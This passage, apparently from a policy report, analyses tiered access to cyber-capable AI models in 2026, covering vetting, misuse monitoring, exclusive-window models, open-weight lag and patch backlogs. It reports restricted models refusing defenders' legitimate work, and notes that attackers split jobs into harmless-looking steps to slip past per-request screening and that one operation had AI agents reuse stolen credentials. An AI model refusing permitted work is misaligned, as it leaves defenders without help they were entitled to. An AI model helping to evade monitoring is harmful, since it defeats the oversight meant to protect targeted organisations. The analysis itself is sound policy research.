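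A physical security key is a small device that a person needs to log in, so a thief who has only tricked someone out of a password can't get in. OpenAI also turns off passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery for individuals in the programme, so anyone who loses their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. New accounts had to comply from 1 September, and existing users had to comply by 1 October or lose access.

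Neither meeting the requirements nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval. OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen other people's security. Even after approval, the normal safeguards apply by default. An administrator has to enable the relaxed ones for particular people or projects, and users of OpenAI's coding app then switch them on before making a request. This makes it harder to use them by accident during ordinary work.

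Users must also agree to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. This is the most important condition and the hardest to check. OpenAI can verify that someone works for a security firm, but it can't confirm permission with the owner of every system the firm's staff test. If a user breaks the agreement, OpenAI has grounds to remove them, and investigators can use the identity checks to find out who they are.

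Customers can't resell access or build it into a service for others unless they join the partner programme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A partner's clients don't automatically get direct access themselves, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. A consultancy's hospital clients, for example, would therefore get protection but no accounts of their own, leaving them dependent on the consultancy.

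### How Anthropic and Google differ

In May, OpenAI and Anthropic made very different decisions about public access to models of similar ability. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three, as Axios reported, a gap too small to mean much. OpenAI gave the public a restricted version of its model, while Anthropic offered the public nothing comparable.

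Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in June, when it split one model into Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it falls back to a weaker model that could still answer, whereas a blocked user of GPT-5.5 might get only a warning. In October, Anthropic folded Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which it rebuilt around three access tiers, according to Riley. The two companies now run fairly similar systems, although Anthropic started with a small closed group and OpenAI with an application form.

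Google has relied more on timing. On 30 September it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, and vetted defenders got it first (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's two-week stage for Gemini 4 Carbon worked in much the same way. A temporary stage is simpler to run than permanent tiers because Google has to vet only one group, and only for a while. But once the stage ends, vetting no longer separates defenders from anyone else, so the safeguards on the general version have to be good enough for every customer.

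OpenAI's counterpart in biology is a model called GPT-Rosalind. Verification is likely to be harder in biology because it can't rely on ownership. A security team can have clear permission to attack its own server, but owning a pathogen sample doesn't give anyone permission to misuse it, so a developer would have to judge the applicant's institution, laboratory and research purpose instead. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes placing models for biological design in a higher tier than general models of equal ability, because misuse could do more damage. It also proposes that regulators or an independent body define the tiers, which would stop each company from setting its own standard for the same dangerous skill.

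### Refusing defenders and admitting attackers

Any check on applicants will admit some attackers and turn away some defenders, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier, of whom 100 are attackers who intend to misuse it and the rest are defenders. A check that rejects 95% of the attackers and 5% of the defenders admits five attackers and turns away 495 defenders. A stricter check might reject 99% of the attackers and 15% of the defenders. It would admit one attacker and turn away 1,485 defenders, so it would keep out four more attackers but also 990 more defenders.

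Which check is better depends on what the tier allows. If an admitted attacker could do little more than review code, the looser check is clearly better. If he could attack hospitals with a model that works largely by itself, the stricter check may well be better because it admits four fewer attackers. This is the main argument for having several tiers, since a developer with only one has to use the same check for both kinds of access.

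OpenAI's main announcements of the programme from February to August give no figures for how many applicants it refused or how many members it later removed, so outsiders can't estimate how often it makes either kind of mistake. Attackers would learn little if OpenAI published those numbers, and defenders could see whether the process is as objective as OpenAI intends.

A correct check can also fail later, because an approved researcher may change jobs, share an account with a colleague or decide to sell what the model finds. This is presumably one reason OpenAI keeps monitoring people after verifying them. The Vanguard USA reports that with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added more identity and account-security requirements and has the model check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

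### What can leak from a recipient

Because the developer hosts the model, a recipient with weak security doesn't expose the weights, but it can expose its login details, which would let a thief use the model as the recipient. Physical security keys make this harder for accounts that people log in to. Programs instead send a long secret code with each request, and staff sometimes leave these codes in files where others can find them. OpenAI requires that requests to GPT-6 Cyber that use such codes come from approved network addresses, so a stolen code doesn't work elsewhere, though an attacker already inside the approved network could still use it.

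The model's answers can leak as well, and account controls cannot recall them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A security firm that stored similar exploits for unpatched software would be an excellent target. A thief could use them without the model, so withdrawing the firm's access would come too late. Developers that vet recipients should therefore ask them how they store findings and how soon they delete exploits they no longer need, as well as how they protect their accounts.

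Rivals may also want the answers to copy the model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs to give it some of the same skills. OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including from groups trying to distil its models. Monitoring can help because distillation generally takes many requests, though these are easier to hide among a big partner's accounts than in a single researcher's account.

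A developer that hosts its model can close a user's account, slow the user's access, or retire a whole version. OpenAI, for example, will remove the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview from its API on 1 February 2027. These powers are more useful the sooner the developer notices a problem, which requires reading or scanning what customers do.

### Monitoring and privacy

Many businesses instead want zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. A bank might insist on this because its requests contain unpublished code or details of its security weaknesses. Security work is particularly sensitive because the provider's logs would contain a list of ways to break into its customers' systems.

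In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on such use, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform and OpenAI knows less about who they are. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention. Customers who have zero data retention and want to use GPT-6 Cyber must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. They can opt out of having their Daybreak use help train future models, but that doesn't determine whether OpenAI monitors it for misuse.

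Anthropic is trying to monitor for misuse while keeping customers' conversations private. *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the plan in September, and a public test version followed in November. Customers store their conversations with the model in their own cloud accounts and encrypt them with their own keys. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that automated systems scan the conversations for signs of misuse, but that no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them.

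The system looks for patterns across many requests, because an attacker can divide a job into steps that each look harmless. Older safeguards for these customers screened each request separately, so they could not look for such patterns. Anthropic had documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. When the new system finds something suspicious, it creates a report without the text of the conversation, and the customer's security team investigates.

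This should work well against a dishonest employee, a stolen account or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to catch all of them. It is less reassuring when the customer is a front for attackers, because that company would be investigating its own alert and Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations to check. Customers also pay for the storage, which matters more to a volunteer project than to a bank. For the most dangerous tiers, developers may have to insist that their own staff can look at the evidence, and accept that some honest customers will refuse.

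### Complaints about restricted models

Defenders complain most about refusals. Axios reported in August that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Even verified users in the highest tier still had this problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced requests, and security researchers told the company that refusals persisted. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far less often.

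That answer helped only those who could get access to Red. In November, some researchers said the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, The Vanguard USA reports. OpenAI's results support part of this complaint. In one test, models had to write working exploits for known flaws in common business software, which a defender might need to do to confirm that a patch works. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra under Blue refused all of them, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*.

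Attackers who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of an older open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. But defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did during the July break-in. So on the tasks that Blue refuses, a defender with the time and hardware can match the attacker's tools. But he loses the advantage of a better model, which the programme was meant to give him.

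The complaint is strongest for tests on a defender's own machines, where the risk to others is low and the benefit is clear. OpenAI let verified users run such a test with GPT-5.5 in May, but its newest models generally apply the same safeguards under Blue as they do for the public. OpenAI's caution is reasonable, because Astra can do far more harm than GPT-5.5 if misused. But the company could allow more work inside sealed test environments without allowing attacks on live systems.

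OpenAI says it expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying users, the systems they target and their authority to test those systems. In the meantime, it asks defenders to report clearly defensive requests that its safeguards block, including the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. These reports can help OpenAI correct its classifiers, but a support request is too slow for a team dealing with a break-in.

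## How long the first group should have the capability alone

An exclusive window helps only if the first group finishes its protective work before attackers get a similar capability. Ending the window too soon wastes the head start, but extending it too long keeps other people waiting, including defenders outside the group. Long before AI developers faced this decision, economists studied the similar question of how long someone who finds a software flaw should give its maker to fix it before telling the public.

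### Disclosure deadlines

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who decides when to publish a software flaw and a software maker that decides when to release a patch. If the planner publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before anyone has a patch. If the planner never publishes, the maker has little reason to hurry, and attackers may find the flaw themselves before the patch is released.

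The maker is slow because its customers bear most of the losses. Suppose each week without a patch costs customers $1 million and the maker $100,000 in lost business. The maker could finish a week sooner by spending $300,000 on extra programmers, but it would lose money by doing so. Now suppose publishing the flaw at the deadline would make both losses ten times as large. Each week of delay after the deadline would cost the maker $1 million, so it would hire the programmers.

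Arora and colleagues conclude that the planner should shorten the deadline to get the maker to release a patch sooner, sometimes so much that the patch and the publication arrive together. They also find that giving the maker longer does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the planner can set an even shorter deadline, though this sometimes raises the total cost by hurting users who have no workaround.

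The best policy also depends on how easily attackers can find flaws. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) finds that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. In that case, they would probably find the flaw anyway, so keeping it secret protects few people. Since AI has made the search easy, Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defenders' remaining advantage is having a better AI model than the attackers.

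### A race with unequal pipelines

Landolt and colleagues turned this idea into a game with three players: a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first, choosing how many weeks the defender alone can use a new AI model while the attacker has the previous one. The developer can also choose zero weeks, which gives both sides the new model at once, or an embargo, which withholds it from both for all 48 weeks of the game.

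The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw. Every week, each attempts one step, and the chance of success depends on which AI model they have. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About 11% of all users then install the patch each week, so it takes nine weeks to reach everyone. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also find the flaw faster by working backwards from the patch. An attack does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more users do.

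To solve the game, the researchers start with the last week, work out each side's best action in every possible situation, and then do the same for each earlier week back to the first. This gives the expected damage for every window the developer could choose. They then add a penalty for each week the developer withholds the model and pick the window with the lowest total.

Their estimates of the models' abilities show how early access helps the defender. With Mythos Preview, either side has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw in a week, so this step takes 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. The attacker then has a 26% weekly chance of writing an exploit. The defender has a 31% weekly chance of writing a patch and a 37% weekly chance of testing it successfully, then needs another week to ship it. In total, the attacker takes about seven weeks on average and the defender about ten.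 But an attacker who has only Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, takes nearly twelve. Early access therefore turns an average three-week lead for the attacker into a lead of about a week and a half for the defender.

Landolt and colleagues first gave the attacker and the defender the same model, and repeated this for five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. As the models improved, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which is mainly the negative of the expected damage, hardly changed, going from −13.79 to −13.22. When they gave the defender Mythos Preview and left the attacker with Opus 4.6, welfare improved to −9.47 and the attack frequency fell to 0.26.

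They blame the poor result under equal access on the defender's longer series of steps, but their own estimates suggest that it also came from models improving faster at writing exploits than at testing patches. With GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 39 weeks for the attacker and 35 for the defender, so the extra steps alone did not put the defender behind. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attacker's weekly chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, from 4% to 26%, while the defender's chance of testing a patch only tripled. If later models improve more at patching than at attacking, releasing them to everyone at once may do less harm.

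The researchers also tested whether early access remained the best choice when they varied the estimated abilities. For each of four upgrades from one model to the next, they drew 150 random sets of abilities. Early access beat both immediate release and an embargo in 80% to 95% of the draws, most often for the upgrade to Mythos Preview. For that upgrade with a single flaw, the median best window was 12 weeks, and most draws gave 9 to 15 weeks. With two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks.

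The window is presumably longer with two flaws because the defender can work on only one each week. The researchers could not solve the game for more than three flaws, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands. Real security teams can work on many flaws at once, so it would be wrong to add 12 weeks for each one. Still, the comparison suggests the right length depends heavily on how much work the first group has and how many people it has to do it.

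### How much the assumptions matter

Landolt and colleagues had no data on the losses a week's delay causes a developer or the public, so they tried a range of values. They chose 0.05 units of damage a week, which lies in the range where the best window is neither zero nor as long as possible. The 168-day result depends on that choice, and a higher value would shorten the window. At 0.05, a 24-week window causes a loss of 1.2 units, compared with a gain of 3.48 for the defender. Early access remained better than immediate release at every value they examined for the Mythos upgrade, so the evidence for having a window is stronger than the evidence for any particular length.

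The weekly chances of success are also estimates rather than measurements. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to play five experts, including a malware specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona read test results for the AI models and estimated how often each step would succeed. The random draws reflect disagreement among the five personas, which may make the same mistakes because they are all the same language model. The 80% to 95% figure is therefore not the probability that early access is right in practice.

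The game also makes defence easier than it really is in several ways. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. All defenders have early access, whereas Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. Landolt and colleagues assume that everyone has installed a patch within nine weeks, but that figure comes from an industry average of 63 days, and many users will take longer than average. But their attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores his own costs, which overstates the harm.

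The game's biggest limitation for choosing a length is that the attacker must use the older model for all 168 days, even if rival companies release a comparable one to the defender's. The defender also works at the same pace however long the window lasts, so the game leaves out the main reason Arora and colleagues give for a short deadline, that it makes people hurry.

### Adding substitutes

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assumes that attackers may obtain a substitute before the window ends, through theft, distillation, a rival's model or access bought through an intermediary. A substitute only has to be good enough for the task, so a model could replace Mythos Preview for finding flaws even if it is too weak to carry out a whole attack.

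Attackers with several slow routes to a capability can get it sooner than the fastest route alone would suggest. Suppose they would wait an average of two years for a suitable rival model, three years for a successful copy and eight years for a theft. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of succeeding, their yearly rates add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/8, or about 0.96. The average wait for the first success is then about a year.

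Commey uses rates like these to calculate the chance that defenders finish in time. Let μ be the yearly rate at which early recipients finish deploying protection, and λ the yearly rate at which attackers obtain a substitute. A rate of 2 means an average wait of half a year. Defenders succeed if they finish before the public release, which comes after τ years, and before attackers obtain their first substitute.

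With constant rates, the chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives the chance that defenders succeed at that moment. Adding this up for every moment from 0 to τ gives the total chance of success:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win if the window never closed. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

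As an illustration, Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year, so attackers wait an average of nearly 13 months for a substitute. The table shows how the chance of success then depends on the defenders' speed and the window.

| Defenders' average time to finish | Window | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 2 weeks | 7% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 12 months | 64% |
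| 6 months (μ = 2) | No end | 68% |
| 2 months (μ = 6) | 6 months | 84% |

Doubling a six-month window raises the chance from 52% to 64%, but making defenders three times as fast raises it to 84%. Even with a permanent window, the slower defenders would have only a 68% chance, because attackers would still find substitutes. A developer choosing between a longer window and engineers to help its partners should usually choose the engineers. The US government also tried to speed up defenders' work in July by launching Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find, but Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone had repaired them.

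The two-week row is probably too optimistic. Commey's constant rates give defenders the same chance of finishing in the first week as in any other, but a hospital that has to test every change for a month cannot finish in two weeks. The formula may also be too pessimistic about longer windows. If defenders reliably take five months and substitutes reliably arrive after six, all the defenders finish in time. To choose a length with any confidence, developers would need to know how much both times vary, as well as their averages.

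The formula covers a single typical deployment. A company could have a high chance of protecting its own systems early and still leave most other people exposed, so how many people the first group can protect matters as well as how fast it acts.

### When withholding delays the wrong people

The formula compares attackers with defenders who already have access. Commey also considers defenders outside the first group, who may need a substitute for the model too. A criminal gang can use stolen accounts or a copied model, but a small hospital may lack both the skills and the legal freedom to do the same. If attackers find substitutes faster than these defenders do, withholding the model gives the attackers an advantage.

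Commey's starting values for the rate of finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for excluded defenders. After a year, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have found one. An immediate release would then help the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. Defenders would gain more capability in total than attackers if the model was at least 78% as useful to each defender as to each attacker.

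The comparison changes if defenders have better alternatives. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would help another 82% of attackers but only 22% of defenders. The comparison can also change if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Some defenders can find a substitute, as Hugging Face did when it used the open model GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and few hospitals could have done this.

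Unskilled attackers complicate the argument for release because they rarely have another way to get a comparable capability, so a public release gives them almost all of it at once. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should release a model whenever skilled attackers can get a substitute. Developers also have to consider how much harm unskilled attackers would do, how much more defenders would protect, and whether the release could be undone.

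ORF Middle East argues for open models on similar grounds, saying that those who write the approved lists cannot predict who will be attacked next. That argument supports publishing weights only if doing so adds more protection than misuse, which nobody has measured.

### Four policies compared

Commey compared the benefits and harms of four policies over time, counting hosted models as "controlled access" and using "public release" to mean publishing the weights. Most of the staged releases of 2026 would therefore still count as controlled access even after anyone could pay to use the model. If a hosted model's safeguards work, ending the exclusive window helps attackers much less than publishing the weights would, so the developer can end it early with less risk.

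| Policy | Welfare at Commey's starting values (higher is better) | Share of tested combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The last column comes from 2,048 combinations of 13 uncertain inputs, such as how fast attackers find substitutes and how much misuse the safeguards prevent. The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for these inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

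In these results, open weights with few restrictions can do best when misuse is rare, because safeguards then mostly get in the way of honest users. With moderate misuse, safeguards are worth having, and immediate release does well if many defenders can use the model. With more misuse, giving defenders early access is better because delaying wider release prevents harm. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and skilled attackers have few substitutes.

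At Commey's starting values, the best window is 1.72 years, compared with 24 weeks in the Landolt game. Neither figure is a sound recommendation. Commey considered windows of up to two years, and his result is close to that limit. His window also postpones the permanent risks of publishing weights, so it can be worthwhile even after defenders have finished their work. If a head start were the window's only benefit, the best length would shrink towards zero as attackers found substitutes faster.

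A developer's own interests may also lead it to make the window too short or too long. Landolt and colleagues warn that it may choose too short a window because it bears the cost of the delay while other people get much of the protection. Commey warns that it may restrict a model for too long because restricted access can protect subscription revenue and keep customers dependent. Neither mistake is certain, but for a hosted model that the company is eager to sell, the pressure to release early seems greater, especially once a rival has something similar.

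### How far open models lag behind

Open-weight models put a practical limit on the length of these windows, at least in computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months in similar tests of models from January to September 2025.

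The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and longer simulated attacks on networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The institute considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

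Open models are often cheaper too. At advertised prices, a long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on these networks, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

Later evidence is broadly consistent with this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index by the research organisation Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch and the UK institute used different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown since July.

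The lag can be shorter for a particular task. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed, compared with three in ten for Mythos Preview. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker overall than the newest leading models. The Decoder wrote that the results seemed to fit the four-to-seven-month pattern.

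Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved some long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025, but that the best closed models were still more reliable at recovering from setbacks and finishing a long operation. An exclusive window may therefore last longer for complete attacks than for finding individual flaws.

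Later tests suggest that Uren (2026) was premature in arguing in June that open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released to the public in July, failed every attempt to take over a well-protected simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run. The testers had switched off Astra's safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a configuration error made the attack easier, so this doesn't show that Astra could defeat a good security team. Defenders could still gain a lot from several months with a model that much stronger than the free ones.

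The debate has also changed since June. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his view after the wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". We can't tell from the number of disclosures alone whether attackers used open models, closed models or neither.

The open-weight lag is only a rough guide to when attackers get a substitute. They may steal access to a closed model or get past its safeguards much sooner. They may also need longer than the lag suggests, because running a model is harder than downloading it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, though attackers could rent them or use the hosted version.

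Suppose attackers get a substitute after five and a half months on average, the middle of the institute's July range. In Commey's formula, λ is about 2.2 a year. Defenders who need six months on average would have a 42% chance of finishing within a six-month window. Extending the window to a year would raise that chance only to 47%, but cutting their average time to two months would raise it to 72%. A developer gains less by extending the window when substitutes arrive sooner.

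The lag also limits the time for organisations that join late. Four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview would end between early August and early November, so Glasswing's second group, which joined on 2 June, would have only two to five months. The 168 days in the Landolt game would end on 22 September, within this period, so attackers could have a free substitute before defenders had used all 168 days. However, the institute cautions that past lags do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview.

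A developer shouldn't automatically end the first group's exclusive access when an open model matches the restricted model on a test. The open model may be less reliable, or too expensive for most attackers to run. But once that happens, the developer needs a better reason to keep other defenders waiting than the head start it hoped to give the first group.

### Longer timescales in biology

The tests of the open-weight lag cover computer security, and the UK institute warns against applying the July results to other capabilities. The most obvious difference in biology is that protection takes longer. A software maker can sometimes patch a flaw in days, while researchers may need years to develop, test and manufacture a drug or vaccine. If defenders need an average of two years (μ = 0.5) and λ is still 0.95, they have a 26% chance of finishing first with a one-year window and only a 34% chance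 with an unlimited one.

Attackers may be slower in biology too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag of open models at four to eight months, and reports that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. But someone with a capable model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to cause harm, so a free model alone may not be an adequate substitute. If attackers needed five years on average, the chance of success would be 36% with a one-year window and 63% with a three-year window.

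These examples use assumed rates, so a developer can't use them to set the length of a biology window. They suggest that a window of a few months would rarely give researchers time to develop a new treatment, though it might be enough for quicker work, such as improving how companies screen orders for dangerous genetic material. For slower work, keeping the riskiest abilities under controlled access may make more sense than setting a public release date, since Commey's comparison favours that policy when misuse would be severe and attackers have few substitutes. But this restriction would hurt patients if it kept out researchers who could use the model to develop treatments, so the developer would have to admit many more of them without waiting for the public release.

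## What early access achieved in 2026

In 2026, defenders with early access to AI models found flaws much faster than people could confirm, report and patch them.

### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Anthropic did part of the searching itself, using Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

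Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 findings by trying to reproduce each flaw and reassessing its severity. They judged 90.6% of the findings they checked to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. If the unchecked findings were similar, the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It sent some of the 530 without the outside check because certain maintainers had asked to see findings straight away. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

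*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for flaws of every severity. The latest totals come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic last updated on 2 November.

| Step | 22 May, high or critical | 22 May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
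| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12% between May and November. But over those 164 days, Anthropic's models found about 91 possible flaws a day, Anthropic reported about 21, and maintainers patched about three.

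Many confirmed flaws had also not been reported. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through those firms. Maintainers already knew about some of the rest, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others.

### Why maintainers had patched so few

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. Some fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses a few. And many maintainers were overloaded before Anthropic's reports arrived.

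The 90-day period explains only part of the shortfall. By November it had ended for every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, fewer than 40% would have been fixed. The comparison is rough because the May total probably included duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

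Anthropic's count probably misses some patches. The security company VulnCheck searched public records and found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026), while Anthropic's dashboard counted only 230 entries in the same catalogue. Even if Anthropic undercounted patches by that much, most of the reported flaws would still be unpatched.

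That makes overload the most important of the three reasons. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer who received ten at once and could handle only one at a time would need nearly five months. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. They also had to read through large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people to find the good ones.

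On 8 October, Anthropic said that it too was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). It launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and lets the maintainers check the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every finding in bulk.

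This gets findings to maintainers sooner, but they have to check the findings themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. Some of the difference is because the firms count a finding as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer would never bother to fix it. Curl is only one project, but its experience suggests that the outside check saves maintainers a lot of time.

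### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla moved much faster, fixing 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox. Most of the fixes came in the version it released on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high severity, according to Heal Security. Anthropic reported that an earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in two weeks.

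The stronger model was only part of the reason for the increase. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* describes a system Mozilla built around the model. The system directed the model to particular areas of code, produced tests that reproduced each flaw, removed duplicates and sorted the results by severity. This allowed Mozilla's engineers to confirm and fix the flaws quickly.

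Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its security team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic didn't say how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed, so this result doesn't show whether finding them protected anyone.

Companies like these have several advantages over volunteers. They pay security staff who already know the code. They don't have to persuade a stranger that a report is genuine or agree on a publication date with an outside finder. They also have more control over how fixes reach users. Firefox updates itself on most users' computers, while a fix to an open-source library often has to pass through every product that contains it.

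Anthropic's results with a weaker model suggest that flaws get patched much faster when companies repair their own code. In May it had just released Claude Security, a tool that let business customers scan their code with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws found in Anthropic's scan of open-source code. The business customers may have been fixing easier flaws, but Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies repairing their own code.

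The wider figures for Project Glasswing are less encouraging. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scan added 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, or about one for every 14 flaws. The share of flaws fixed is probably higher than the 7% this ratio implies, because one patch can fix several flaws and a cloud company can repair its own servers without releasing a patch. Still, many well-staffed companies also seem to have had a backlog.

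These figures come from only 33 organisations, about a sixth of the partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate would be fair if the other partners had found about as much, but those that answered may be the ones with the most to report.

### OpenAI's results on Linux and Firefox

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel in mid-October, looking for flaws that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. These flaws are less immediately dangerous than those that work from anywhere on the internet, because an attacker must already have some access to the machine.

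Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how one group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the code most worth checking, and a second found possible flaws there within 12 hours. A third group tried to reproduce each flaw on an isolated machine, and others wrote exploits for the most promising ones. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each distinct flaw exploited.

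| Result | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 2,308 |
| Reproduced in a test | 1,724 |
| Exploited | 948 |
| Exploited and previously unknown | 588 |
| Critical findings reported, with proposed patches, by early November | 304 |
| Exploited and already patched in the official kernel after ten days | 61 |

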